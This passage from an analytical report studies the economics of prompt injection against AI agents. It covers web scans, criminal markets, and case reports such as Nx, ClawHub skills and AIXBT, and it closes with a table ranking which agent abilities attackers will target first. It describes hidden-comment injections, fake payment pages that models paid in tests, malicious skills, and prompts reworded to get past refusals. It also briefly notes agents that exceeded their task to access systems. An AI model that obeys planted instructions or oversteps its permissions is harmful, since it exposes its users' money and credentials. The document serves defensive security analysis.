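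False news is harder to reuse. In the trading study, a false report about one company changed the agent's decision about a different company only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write a new post for each stock. This is hardly an obstacle, since each post costs less than a cent.

### How long an injection lasts

An attacker stops making money from an injection when the company behind the agent blocks it. None of these experiments measured how long that takes, but several tested old attacks on newer models.

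In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the same collection of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and still worked 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the collection included attacks chosen for having worked on the older model.

Abdelnabi and colleagues collected their injections between December 2024 and April 2025, using GPT-4o-mini and a small open model. When they later tried a selection on GPT-5 mini, 47% worked. *REPRO* (2026) also reports that jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own safety rules, often work with few changes on later versions of the same model, but it doesn't measure how often.

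A company can also block an injection without replacing the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their contest in two rounds, and before the second they blocked close copies of the earlier attacks and improved several other defences. Participants made fewer attempts and had fewer successes, but still found new attacks that worked. The researchers later had a language model study the successful attacks from that round and list their techniques. They used the list to generate 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

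A quick response hurts the attacker less if most of the fixed cost went on things they can reuse. Suppose an injection reaches 100 agents a day and works on half of them. With the other baseline values, it brings in about $3,000 a day and takes almost a week to recover the $20,000 fixed cost. If the company blocks it after three days, the attacker loses about $11,000. But if $18,000 of the fixed cost went on accomplices and bank accounts, the attacker can reuse them with a new injection, which would cost $2,000 and pay for itself in less than a day. In this example, losing the accomplices and accounts would cost the attacker nine times as much as losing the injection.

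## Observations of hostile web pages and criminal markets

Experiments show how attackers could exploit AI agents, but not how many are trying. To find out, researchers have searched the web for instructions aimed at agents and watched the forums where criminals sell tools to one another.

In April 2026, Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. Most of the matches were in articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and people then checked the results.

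Many of the real injections were pranks. Others were written to guide how AI assistants summarized a page, keep them away from it, or get them to recommend a business. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

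Three security companies reached more alarming conclusions, and all three sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. Sewani described Forcepoint's findings in April in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, and Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* in July.

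| Source | Method | Findings | Evidence that an agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Phrase search, then a model, then human review | Mostly pranks, search manipulation and crude experiments | None |
| Unit 42 | The company's own monitoring data | A scam advert and 12 other cases, including forced payments and file deletion | None |
| Sewani | Four phrases in the company's monitoring data | 10 pages, two of which ask for money | None |
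| Zscaler | Analysis of malicious sites, then tests on 26 models | Two campaigns: a payment scam and a fake cryptocurrency site | Four models paid in a test without real money |

Unit 42 writes that indirect injection is "no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he doesn't show an agent carrying out any of the ten instructions. Judging by the aims he lists, five of the ten would earn the attackers nothing directly. The page that asks for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual word for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of such a puzzle.

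### How many pages, and what they want

Google reported that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year. Google didn't publish the number of cases, which matters because a rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, unlike a rise from 2,500 to 3,300.

The total can also grow when attackers add injections at a steady rate, because old injections stay online. The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* checked archived copies of pages that contained injections in October 2025. About 66% of the copies from a year earlier already had one.

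The same study gives the counts that the companies leave out. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections, some with more than one aim. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and 4,093 were meant to stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the model's own instructions.

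These proportions depend heavily on where researchers look. Unit 42 found that 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data, whereas only about 1% of those in the academic study tried to run commands, such as deleting a database. A security company's monitoring data may contain more suspicious sites than a general archive. Unit 42 gives no totals, so its 14.2% could be a handful of sites.

The injections with the clearest business purpose try to influence recommendations. The academic study found 1,521 of them on 139 sites. Google noticed that some were becoming more sophisticated, including a long one that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Companies that sell such tools can advertise openly, so they don't need criminal forums to find customers.

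### What the searches miss

A search for well-known phrases misses attackers who avoid them, and skilled attackers have good reason to do so because many security filters look for the same phrases. Google's finding that attacks are crude may therefore partly reflect how Google searched. Phrase searches also tend to miss injections in other languages or in disguised text. They can't find false news written to mislead a trading agent, because it contains no instruction.

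Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything that requires a login. This is a serious gap, because social media lets an attacker, without building a website or attracting visitors, place text where many agents may read it. A web archive also doesn't include emails, calendar invitations or shared documents, which are the easiest ways to reach the design firm's agent. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler.

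In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) avoided some of these problems by searching for hidden text instead of phrases. Both work at the security company Radware, and Nakibly also works at the Technion, an Israeli university. They studied GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. Many projects there use agents to sort bug reports. Anyone can write these reports and include comments that GitHub hides from human readers but agents still receive.

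Nakibly and Babo first tried a phrase search on one month of posts. After they removed obvious false alarms, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were also false. They then searched about 143 million posts for hidden text and had language models classify it. The models labelled 1,019 posts as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32. The models had labelled another 11 attacks as something else, which brought the total to 43, or one attack in 3.3 million posts.

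### Attacks where agents hold keys

Attacks on GitHub were rare, but 19 of the 43 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. Those 19 made up 0.8% of all the hidden text for AI that Nakibly and Babo confirmed, about ten times the share of injections on the wider web that tried to steal data. The difference makes economic sense, because coding agents often hold credentials, while many AI systems that read web pages only summarize them.

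The attackers also put more work into each target. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project used. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's files. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. This fits Herley's theory that targeted attackers have to pick unusually valuable victims.

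Some of the attackers may not have been criminals. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted projects with bug bounty programs. Another eleven attacks came from a single account, whose owner asked agents to promote the account's projects by giving them "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes.

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks on five models, and few worked. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. Removing the hidden comments before the models read the posts stopped all the attacks.

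### A planted instruction is not a theft

An attacker earns nothing from a hidden payment instruction until an agent reads it, follows it and completes the payment, and the attacker keeps the money. Finding such an instruction through a web search shows only that someone planted it.

The success rates cited earlier from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* come from testing 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarize a page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received only the page's plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, and 0.2% with the page's full code. None of the models had tools, so the tests can't show how often an agent would pay.

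Zscaler found a fake website for programmers with hidden text instructing agents to buy a $3 licence key by card or cryptocurrency. To test whether agents would pay, the company built one that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models without real money. Four models paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the easiest model to hijack in the large competition described earlier.

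There is no evidence that the site took money from anyone's agent. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount requested on the site. The money may have come from other scams.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the two campaigns Zscaler described resulted in "financial losses". The OECD states that such entries don't represent its official views. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the payments came from Zscaler's own tests. A defender who counted incidents in the database would therefore include an unproven theft.

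Even if agents did pay, the attacker would earn only $3 from each. If the scheme cost $2,000, the attacker kept every payment in full, and the same share of visiting agents paid as in Zscaler's test (4 in 26), breaking even would take about 4,300 visits from agents that can pay without human approval. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the amount may be small on purpose, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a low limit would force the attacker to find more victims, but it would not prevent the theft.

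The site also tries to sell the useless key to human programmers. Adding hidden text for agents costs almost nothing, so the attacker could make a profit even if very few agents pay.

Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each leading to a similar site. The sites used different stories, including copyright disputes and market reports, so one person or group may have been testing which story works best. One of the sites, which offers running shoes for $45, had already appeared in Unit 42's report as a separate case. Unit 42 and Sewani also describe the same page, designed to get agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Adding up the companies' cases would therefore count some attackers more than once.

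The same wording appears on several sites, which Sewani takes as a sign that attackers share organized tools. It could also appear because people copy jokes and protest messages. In the academic study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, and most of these injections were unrelated to theft. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither Google's team nor Forcepoint's had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

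### Getting a scam past an AI guard

Unit 42's most convincing example of an attack for profit is a page it reported in December 2025 that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. The injections didn't try to take money from an agent.

If the advert had passed the check, people would have bought the glasses and the seller would have profited as in any other scam, without needing a new way to turn access into money. Fooling a single checker could also have put the advert in front of thousands of people, so even a low success rate might have been worthwhile. Unit 42 doesn't know of any confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in real use.

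This suggests that criminals may first use prompt injection to protect the scams they already run. Companies that use AI to screen adverts, emails or sellers could therefore become targets even if their agents hold no money or credentials.

### Injection tools for $150 a month

In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals had begun to advertise tools for attacking agents. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions.

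A calendar invitation may appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an agent that summarizes the day's meetings could read the attacker's text without any action by the victim. Criminals also plan to put injections in adverts, which would let them reach visitors to websites they don't control.

Proofpoint doubts that all of these methods work. In one sample PDF, the instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never process. The company calls the methods experimental and hasn't seen criminals use hidden email injections regularly or on a large scale.

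If the tools worked well, $150 would be a low price. In the invented baseline, the attacker keeps $60 from each successful theft, so three thefts a month would pay for the subscription. One might expect a seller with a reliable tool to charge more or use it personally. Herley and Florêncio made a similar argument about stolen cards that sell for far less than their supposed value.

The price could also be low even if the tools work. A seller may know how to write injections but lack the money mules needed to profit from using them. The tools may also be cheap because they are easy to make. *Agent Against Agent* reports spending about $135 on AI to develop an automated injection system, which is less than the price of one month's subscription. Competition among sellers would push the price towards the cost of making the tool, even if some buyers earned much more from it.

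An advertised price is what a seller hopes to charge, and roughly what an unskilled criminal would have to pay for a ready-made tool. Ten subscribers would bring in $1,500 a month, but the advert isn't evidence that anyone has subscribed. The final price may differ from the advertised one, as with exploit brokers. Renewals would be much better evidence that a tool works, since a buyer whose attacks kept failing would probably cancel.

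### Criminal AI services

Most AI products on criminal forums are for deceiving people, not AI agents. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, describes services that write phishing emails, translate messages to victims, forge documents and sort stolen data. Rapid7 says most sellers don't have their own model but resell access to an ordinary one, with instructions meant to get around its safety rules.

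The cheapest memberships cost a few dozen dollars, while professional systems can cost thousands. Rapid7 warns that these prices change quickly because of fraud, police action and rebranding, and it calls some of the smaller services "scam-of-the-month" products. The maker of the best-known service closed it in August 2023, but other sellers still use its name for products that share none of its code.

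It nevertheless considers the demand real, and *AI in the underground* by Sophos, another security company, gives some support for this. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime. Several recruiters who had previously looked for programmers and scammers were now looking for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. A job offer is a better sign of demand than a sales advert because the person making it expects to pay. But Sophos doesn't report that these recruits were supposed to attack agents.

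Buyers have difficulty knowing whom to trust. Sophos saw two new sellers quickly receive endorsements from other accounts, but such endorsements are easy to fake. One forum's administrator described a hacking tool in almost the same words as a public post from the day before. Sophos didn't test any of the products. Some forum members doubt that AI is useful at all, and others worry that it will take away their work writing malware.

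In March 2026, a group announced a marketplace that it says uses machine learning to remove the junk from stolen company data, so that buyers can purchase only the parts they want. If this works, files that attackers steal through an agent could sell for more, making attacks on agents more profitable even though nobody designed the service for that purpose.

Other sellers offer fake selfies and videos meant to pass the identity checks for opening an account. According to Rapid7, criminals can use these accounts to launder money. A steady supply of them would make it easier to move money without human mules, whose scarcity limits how far an attack on agents can grow. Defenders could therefore reduce the share of stolen money that thieves can cash out by improving identity checks at banks, without changing the agents.

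### The trade in stolen AI accounts

Criminals also buy and sell access to legitimate AI services. Sophos found sellers offering API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. An API key lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. An agent often holds one to call the model it runs on, so anyone who steals the key can sell that access.

Rapid7 says that criminals with little money often default to stolen access and free tools. A stolen key gives the buyer computing at the victim's expense and hides the buyer's identity from the AI company. A stolen account may be worth more, because it can contain source code, customer data and legal drafts the owner has uploaded.

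For thieves, stolen computing has an advantage over stolen money, because nobody can take it back after the buyer has used it. The seller still has to get paid, but doesn't need a mule to move money out of the victim's bank account. The main limits are how much can be charged to the stolen key and how soon its owner notices.

Suppose a stolen key gives a buyer $500 worth of computing a day for four days. If the thief sells it for 10% of that $2,000 total, the thief earns $200, over three times as much as from a theft in the baseline. If the key had a total spending limit of $50, it would sell for $5 at the same rate.

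These figures are invented, and neither Rapid7 nor Sophos estimates how many accounts are sold or their typical price. Some of the keys on sale may not be stolen, since Sophos also describes shared accounts and brokers. Demand may fall as free models improve, because criminals who can run a good model themselves have less reason to buy access to one. The trade shows that there are buyers for keys, which many agents hold, but it can't yet show whether stealing keys pays better than making agents send money.

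### Will criminals switch to agents?

Proofpoint suspects, though it calls this speculation, that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. The opportunity cost of attacking agents is what criminals could gain by deceiving people instead. Proofpoint expects more attacks as agents become more common. Google also expects more, because agents are becoming more valuable and AI makes attacks cheaper.

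The two companies agree about the direction, but Google's second reason is weaker than it looks because AI also makes it cheaper to deceive people. Rapid7's findings suggest that most criminals use AI this way. In the earlier example, an attacker who could make $10,000 from phishing had to reach about 54,500 agents to make as much. If AI doubled the phishing profit and halved the fixed cost of attacking agents, the attacker would still need to reach the same number of agents. The growing value of agents is a better reason to expect criminals to switch from phishing to attacking agents, because it doesn't also make phishing more profitable.

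Later evidence from GitHub shows no surge so far. Nakibly and Babo found 15 attacks in new posts in June 2026, then 5, 8 and 4 in the next three months. Excluding one account that was seeking stars for its projects, the June count was 4. Over the same period, the rate of hidden messages that projects wrote to coordinate their own agents rose fivefold, so attackers probably had more agents to target. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, and other platforms may differ.

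Criminals can also target people and agents at the same time. The fake website Zscaler described targets both, and the seller of military glasses wanted to fool an AI checker to reach human buyers. Someone who already runs a scam can add hidden instructions for almost nothing and without giving up any income. Proofpoint's argument doesn't apply to these attackers, so they may keep targeting agents even while very few attempts succeed. Their main risk is that the hidden text gives security companies another way to recognize the scam.

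## Case reports of attacks on deployed agents

Case reports, unlike scans of the web, describe attacks that reached agents in use. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, attackers mostly targeted credentials. The one large theft from an agent's own wallet apparently came through an ordinary control panel. In the cases below, no criminal is confirmed to have profited from fooling a model with hidden text.

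| Case | Way in | Agent ability used | Attacker's likely cost | Confirmed loss | Route to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Altered software packages | Searching files | Mostly labour | Over 2,000 secrets, no known sum of money | Using or selling keys, emptying cryptocurrency wallets |
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Free add-ons in a marketplace | Installing and running code | Labour and existing malware | Unknown | Selling passwords, emptying wallets |
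| Instruction file, October 2026 | Text file in a Downloads folder | Installing code | Almost nothing beyond existing malware | None (blocked) | Stolen logins |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | The operator's dashboard | Sending cryptocurrency | Unknown | About $100,000 | Direct theft |
| Indian payment firms, 2026 | Business records and approvals | None reported | Unknown | Tens of millions of rupees | Direct theft |
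| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Error messages from its own service | Reading local data | Almost nothing | None known | Less abuse of its service |

### Searching computers with the victims' own AI

*s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, describes an August 2025 attack on Nx, a free tool that many programmers use to build software. The attacker exploited a mistake in the project's automated build process to publish altered versions of Nx. On each computer that installed one, a malicious program collected passwords and keys and posted them publicly on GitHub under the victim's own account.

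The program also looked for AI coding tools on the computer and prompted them to list files that might hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. This search cost the attacker nothing because it ran on the victims' AI accounts.

The AI search also found very little. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, it succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it took contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Ordinary code in the same program leaked most of the more than 2,000 secrets. About half of the victims had no AI tool installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default settings that confine Gemini to a project's folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. GitGuardian (2025), which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 366 computers on which the program tried to use an AI tool and only 95 on which the tool wrote the list.

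A free search is still worth adding to an attack that would happen anyway. The attacker kept rewording the prompt between versions of the program, although one change made the models refuse more often.

GitGuardian found that over 1,100 of the first batch of stolen keys still worked. Attackers used some of them to make private code public, which exposed another 11,168 working secrets, or about ten for each working key in the first batch. A stolen key can give a thief access to more keys, whereas tricking an agent into paying a false bill doesn't help with the next theft.

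Google describes what happened to one company after an employee's code editor installed the altered software. Within 72 hours, a group had used the employee's stolen token to gain full control of the company's cloud account. The group copied files, shut down live systems and made the company's private code public. Google doesn't name the company or say how much it lost.

It isn't clear that anyone made money. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency when it published its analysis. The attacker also posted the secrets in public, where other criminals could copy them, which must have destroyed much of their resale value. Wiz believes the attacker did this to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. If so, the attacker gave up income to reduce the risk of arrest.

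### Skills that install malware

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills that extend OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers. In February 2026, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked were malicious, according to The Hacker News (2026). In 335 of these, the supposedly required extra software was a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs.

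These skills cost very little to distribute. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) reports at least 1,184 of them from 12 accounts, one of which published 677. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill for free, so an attacker who lost an account could replace it a week later.

Laboratory tests of malicious skills measure how often the agent misbehaves, but these attackers didn't always need it to, because they get the same passwords if a person installs the malware. *ASTELD* (2026) describes fake error messages that got people to paste in the harmful command. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found almost no prompt injection. However, they also use a skill with a fake software requirement as an example of prompt injection, so the result depends on how they classify this trick.

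Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. *ASTELD* cites Koi's count and one by the security company Bitdefender. Guo and colleagues cite a count by Snyk, another security company, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an academic study by Liu and colleagues.

| Who counted | Skills checked | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender | Over 10,700 | Over 824 | About 8% |
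| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The companies all looked at ClawHub, which one campaign had flooded with copies. Liu and colleagues searched several collections and counted only skills they had confirmed to be harmful, but 86 of their 157 still came from a single upload. The percentages also depend on which total is used. *SKILLLITE* cites a report that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, while a very similar number is 8% of the skills Bitdefender checked. Because one person can publish hundreds of copies, these percentages are poor measures of how many criminals are involved or how many people they robbed.

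Installation counts have a similar problem. In July 2026 a malicious skill on another marketplace passed 1.7 million installations. It collected cloud credentials and other keys from programmers' computers and automated build systems. Li and colleagues list ranking manipulation, such as inflating download counts, among the campaign's methods, so there may be far fewer than 1.7 million real victims. The platforms removed the skill within 12 hours of learning about it, but couldn't remove the copies people had already installed.

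### Commissions and token sales

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that make money without stealing passwords. The marketplace had already begun to screen skills automatically.

One offered to compare brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the author's website. It always had to use the links provided, which earned the author a commission. The author could change the list at any time.

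Suppose a broker pays $50 for each new customer, and one user in 20 opens an account. The skill's author then earns $2.50 per user, compared with 60 cents for each agent reached in the invented baseline, and needs no money mules because the broker pays the commission openly. Ordinary comparison websites make money the same way, but the skill's users may have mistaken a paid referral for independent advice. Unit 42 also considers the skill malicious because the author's website had appeared in earlier malware campaigns.

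The other skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. According to Unit 42, the operator bought the token first at the lowest price and could sell once outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. In the trading experiment described earlier, no attacker held the asset whose price the agents pushed up. Unit 42 confirmed several launches but did not report how much the operator earned or how much anyone lost.

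### A text file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start and generally follow it, because programmers use such files to explain their projects. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding one in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions to install a package containing malware. Its software blocked the installation before any code ran, so the attacker gained nothing.

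The attacker probably spent very little, because the package came from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years and only a page of text was new. This fits Allodi and colleagues' theory that attackers reuse old tools while they are still profitable. Operating systems usually prompt the user before running a program from the internet, but not before an agent reads a text file.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* claims in its subtitle that attackers are dropping these files "from the web". In its own tests, the company showed that a website could do this and that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code would then follow the file's instructions. But as David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the company couldn't determine how the customer's file had got there. It sells protection against such attacks, and its evidence of criminal use is one file on one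 computer. About half of its customers had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, which suggests many people could be exposed, but it isn't evidence that many have been attacked.

A week later, on October 29, the marketplace for the code editor Cursor offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The malicious code was in the extension itself, so the attack didn't depend on a model following malicious instructions. Coding tools are good targets for ordinary malware too, because the people who install them tend to have valuable credentials.

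### How AIXBT lost its money

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts comments about cryptocurrency markets. In March 2025 someone took about 55 ether (ETH), worth roughly $100,000, from a wallet the agent controlled.

AIXBT's maintainer blamed unauthorized access to the dashboard that operators use to control the agent. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the team then paused the dashboard and moved its keys. The maintainer said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", but also mentioned malicious prompts. These statements are compatible, since someone who gets into the dashboard can give the agent orders that appear to come from its operator.

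Other accounts blame the model. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports AIXBT's post that it "got baited" into sending the money. The post is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without information about what happened, and AIXBT also gave the wrong amount for the loss. PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* states that the attacker needed no access to credentials. PointGuard AI, a security company that rates AI incidents, cites news coverage rather than its own investigation.

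The maintainer had a reason to defend the agent's reputation but also had access to the system, and moving the keys is consistent with a break-in. The attacker therefore more likely got in through the dashboard. If so, a model that never followed strangers' instructions would not have prevented the theft, but a stronger login or a limit on transfers might have.

Nobody could reverse the transfer. If the thief kept half of the money after laundering it, this one theft earned as much as about 830 successful thefts in the invented baseline.

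### Unauthorized payments in India

In November 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's computer security agency, warned that attackers using AI had made unauthorized payments through banks, financial firms and technology companies. The attackers changed business records or approval arrangements, and the payments then went through the normal process, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

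The attackers used AI in these incidents, but CERT-In doesn't report any attacks on the victims' AI agents. Another Indian agency says the attackers got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers. That agency describes the payments as "multi-crore" (at least 20 million rupees), but CERT-In didn't reveal the amounts or the victims.

In an earlier warning about a similar campaign, CERT-In said that AI agents had cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours. Faster attacks can raise the cash-out share as well as save attackers labour.

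The method would also work against companies that use agents to pay bills. A thief who already has access to the supplier records doesn't need to fool the agent. If the thief changes a supplier's bank details, an agent that correctly pays every approved supplier will pay the thief, even if the agent is immune to prompt injection.

### A company that questioned visiting agents

According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer reported in December 2026 that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, had answered his agent's routine requests with a prompt to provide his login name and email address, along with the agent's model, current task and instructions.

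Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompt and said it wanted to identify automated abuse of its service. It said a high rate of requests had triggered the prompt, but the developer could trigger it with a single request. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the information.

Alibaba Cloud's motive is commercial, like that of the site owners who plant instructions to keep data collectors away. Abuse costs a cloud provider money, and asking an agent to identify who sent it is cheaper than investigating. A provider could also learn from the answers which rival models its customers use, although Alibaba Cloud says it would have used them only for security.

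A large company spends almost nothing to do this, because agents come to it and already trust its replies. But publicity can deter a company more than an anonymous thief with a week-old account, because the company has more to lose. Within days of the developer's report, Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending such prompts.

### What a $600,000 total contains

Popular lists of losses often combine these very different events. For example, mkmkkkkk's *AI Agents Lost $600K+ to Prompt Injection* lists five incidents to promote a free payment security tool.

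| Entry | Figure given | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa | $47,000 | A contest in which people paid to try to talk a bot out of its prize money |
| AIXBT | $106,000 | A theft, apparently through the dashboard |
| Lobstar Wilde | $441,000 | A malfunction, which the list itself calls "state amnesia" |
| EchoLeak | 9.3 out of 10 | The severity score of a flaw that researchers found |
| MCPTox | 72.8% | A success rate in a laboratory test |

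The three sums total $594,000, slightly less than the figure in the title. Without the contest and the malfunction, the total is $106,000, and if the maintainer is right about AIXBT, outsiders stole none of that by fooling a model.

Counting the entries in academic lists can mislead readers in the same way. Li and colleagues describe seven "real-world incidents" involving skills, but only two were criminal campaigns. Four were demonstrations by security researchers, and one was a pair of software flaws that researchers disclosed. In the largest demonstration, researchers advertised a skill on Instagram and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Such a demonstration shows how many people an attacker could reach, but not whether robbing them would be profitable.

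Counting thefts by attackers who use AI as attacks on agents would make the losses look about a thousand times as large as those listed above. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), another AI-generated database entry, links more than $600 million in stolen cryptocurrency to thieves who used AI for deception and for finding flaws. The victims it names are cryptocurrency businesses, not AI agents.

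Some cases are hard to classify. Google describes a theft of several million dollars from a cryptocurrency organization in 2025, which it attributes with moderate confidence to North Korea. A programmer opened a malicious project in a code editor with AI features and ended up running malware. Google doesn't say whether the AI had any part in that decision, so there is no good reason to count the theft as an attack on an agent. CERT-In has also reported that AI agents under evaluation went beyond their task and accessed systems without permission, though no criminal was involved.

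### Which thefts become public

Cryptocurrency thefts show up on a public ledger, but the owner of a copied key may never learn of the theft because the original stays in place. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority said they had not heard of it before. Researchers could count these victims only because the attacker had posted the stolen secrets in public instead of sending them to a private server, as a more careful thief would have done.

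Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about thefts they do discover. Google hid its client's identity and changed the dates, and CERT-In named no victims.

Differences in how often attacks become public can reverse the apparent order of risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of thefts from agents' cryptocurrency wallets become public but only 5% of credential thefts do. A database with nine wallet thefts and five credential thefts would then reflect 10 actual wallet thefts and 100 credential thefts. A defender who ranks threats by the number of published cases is assuming that all types of attack are equally likely to become public.

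Other biases exaggerate the threat. Security companies publicize attacks that their products stop, and "prompt injection" makes a better headline than a stolen dashboard login. Mistakes also spread when databases summarize the news automatically. OECD's database entry *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions both the dashboard and malicious prompts, so someone searching the database for prompt injection could easily count the incident as an example.

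Thefts that use hidden text may also be missing from the records because nobody recognizes them. If the design firm's agent paid a false bill, the owner would probably report it as ordinary invoice fraud, and the police would have no reason to ask whether a person or an agent had read the email.

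## Forecasting which agent capabilities will be attacked first

Published cases are a poor guide to what criminals will attack next, because so many thefts never become public. A defender can learn more by asking what each of an agent's abilities offers an attacker who wants money:

- How many agents can the attacker reach through one channel, such as a web page or a software package?
- How often does the attack work?
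- How much value is within reach of each agent?
- How easily can the attacker turn it into money?
- How likely is somebody to reverse the theft or arrest the attacker?

Reach, success rate and value are N, p and V in the formula for expected profit. Cashing out and reversal together determine the cash-out share, k. If banks reverse a fraction r of the money and middlemen take a fraction m of the rest, then

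k = (1 − r)(1 − m)

In the invented baseline, the attacker keeps 30% of the money, as could happen if banks reverse half of it and middlemen take 40% of the rest. The risk of arrest makes the attack even less attractive.

These quantities multiply, so one very low value can cancel out several high ones. An agent that controls $1 million is worthless to a thief who can't keep any of it. Adding the scores instead can rank such a target too high.

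### Eight abilities compared

In the table, M means measured, I means inferred from evidence about agents or other crimes, and U means unknown. The last column is a forecast of the order in which financially motivated attackers will begin sustained attacks on the capabilities.

| Ability | Reach | Success rate | Value per agent | Cashing out | Reversal or arrest | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
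| Shopping and search recommendations | Every agent that reads a page (I) | 41% and 81% on two models (M) | Profit on extra sales (U) | Easy, through ordinary sales (I) | Very unlikely (I) | 1 |
| Code execution with developer credentials | At least 366 computers in one attack (M) | 12–36% for collecting credentials (M) | Depends on what the keys open (U) | Fairly easy, since buyers exist (I) | Owners can cancel keys but can't retrieve copied data (I) | 2 |
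| Cryptocurrency wallets | Number of such agents unknown (U) | Unknown (U) | About $100,000 in one case, typical balance unknown (U) | Thief has to hide the coins' origin (I) | No reversal, some risk of tracing (I) | 3 |
| Computing capacity | Everyone who installs a skill (I) | 4–66% (M) | Up to the account's spending limit (U) | Fairly easy, by resale (I) | Nobody can take back used computing (I) | 4 |
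| Email and documents | One cheap message per agent (I) | 0–20% for sending out private data (M) | Unknown (U) | Hard without a buyer or extortion (I) | No reversal, but extortion adds risk (I) | 5 |
| Card and bank payments | Every agent that reads a page and can pay (I) | 4 of 26 models in one test (M) | Up to the spending limit (U) | Hard, because it takes mules (I) | Reversal likely (I) | 6 |
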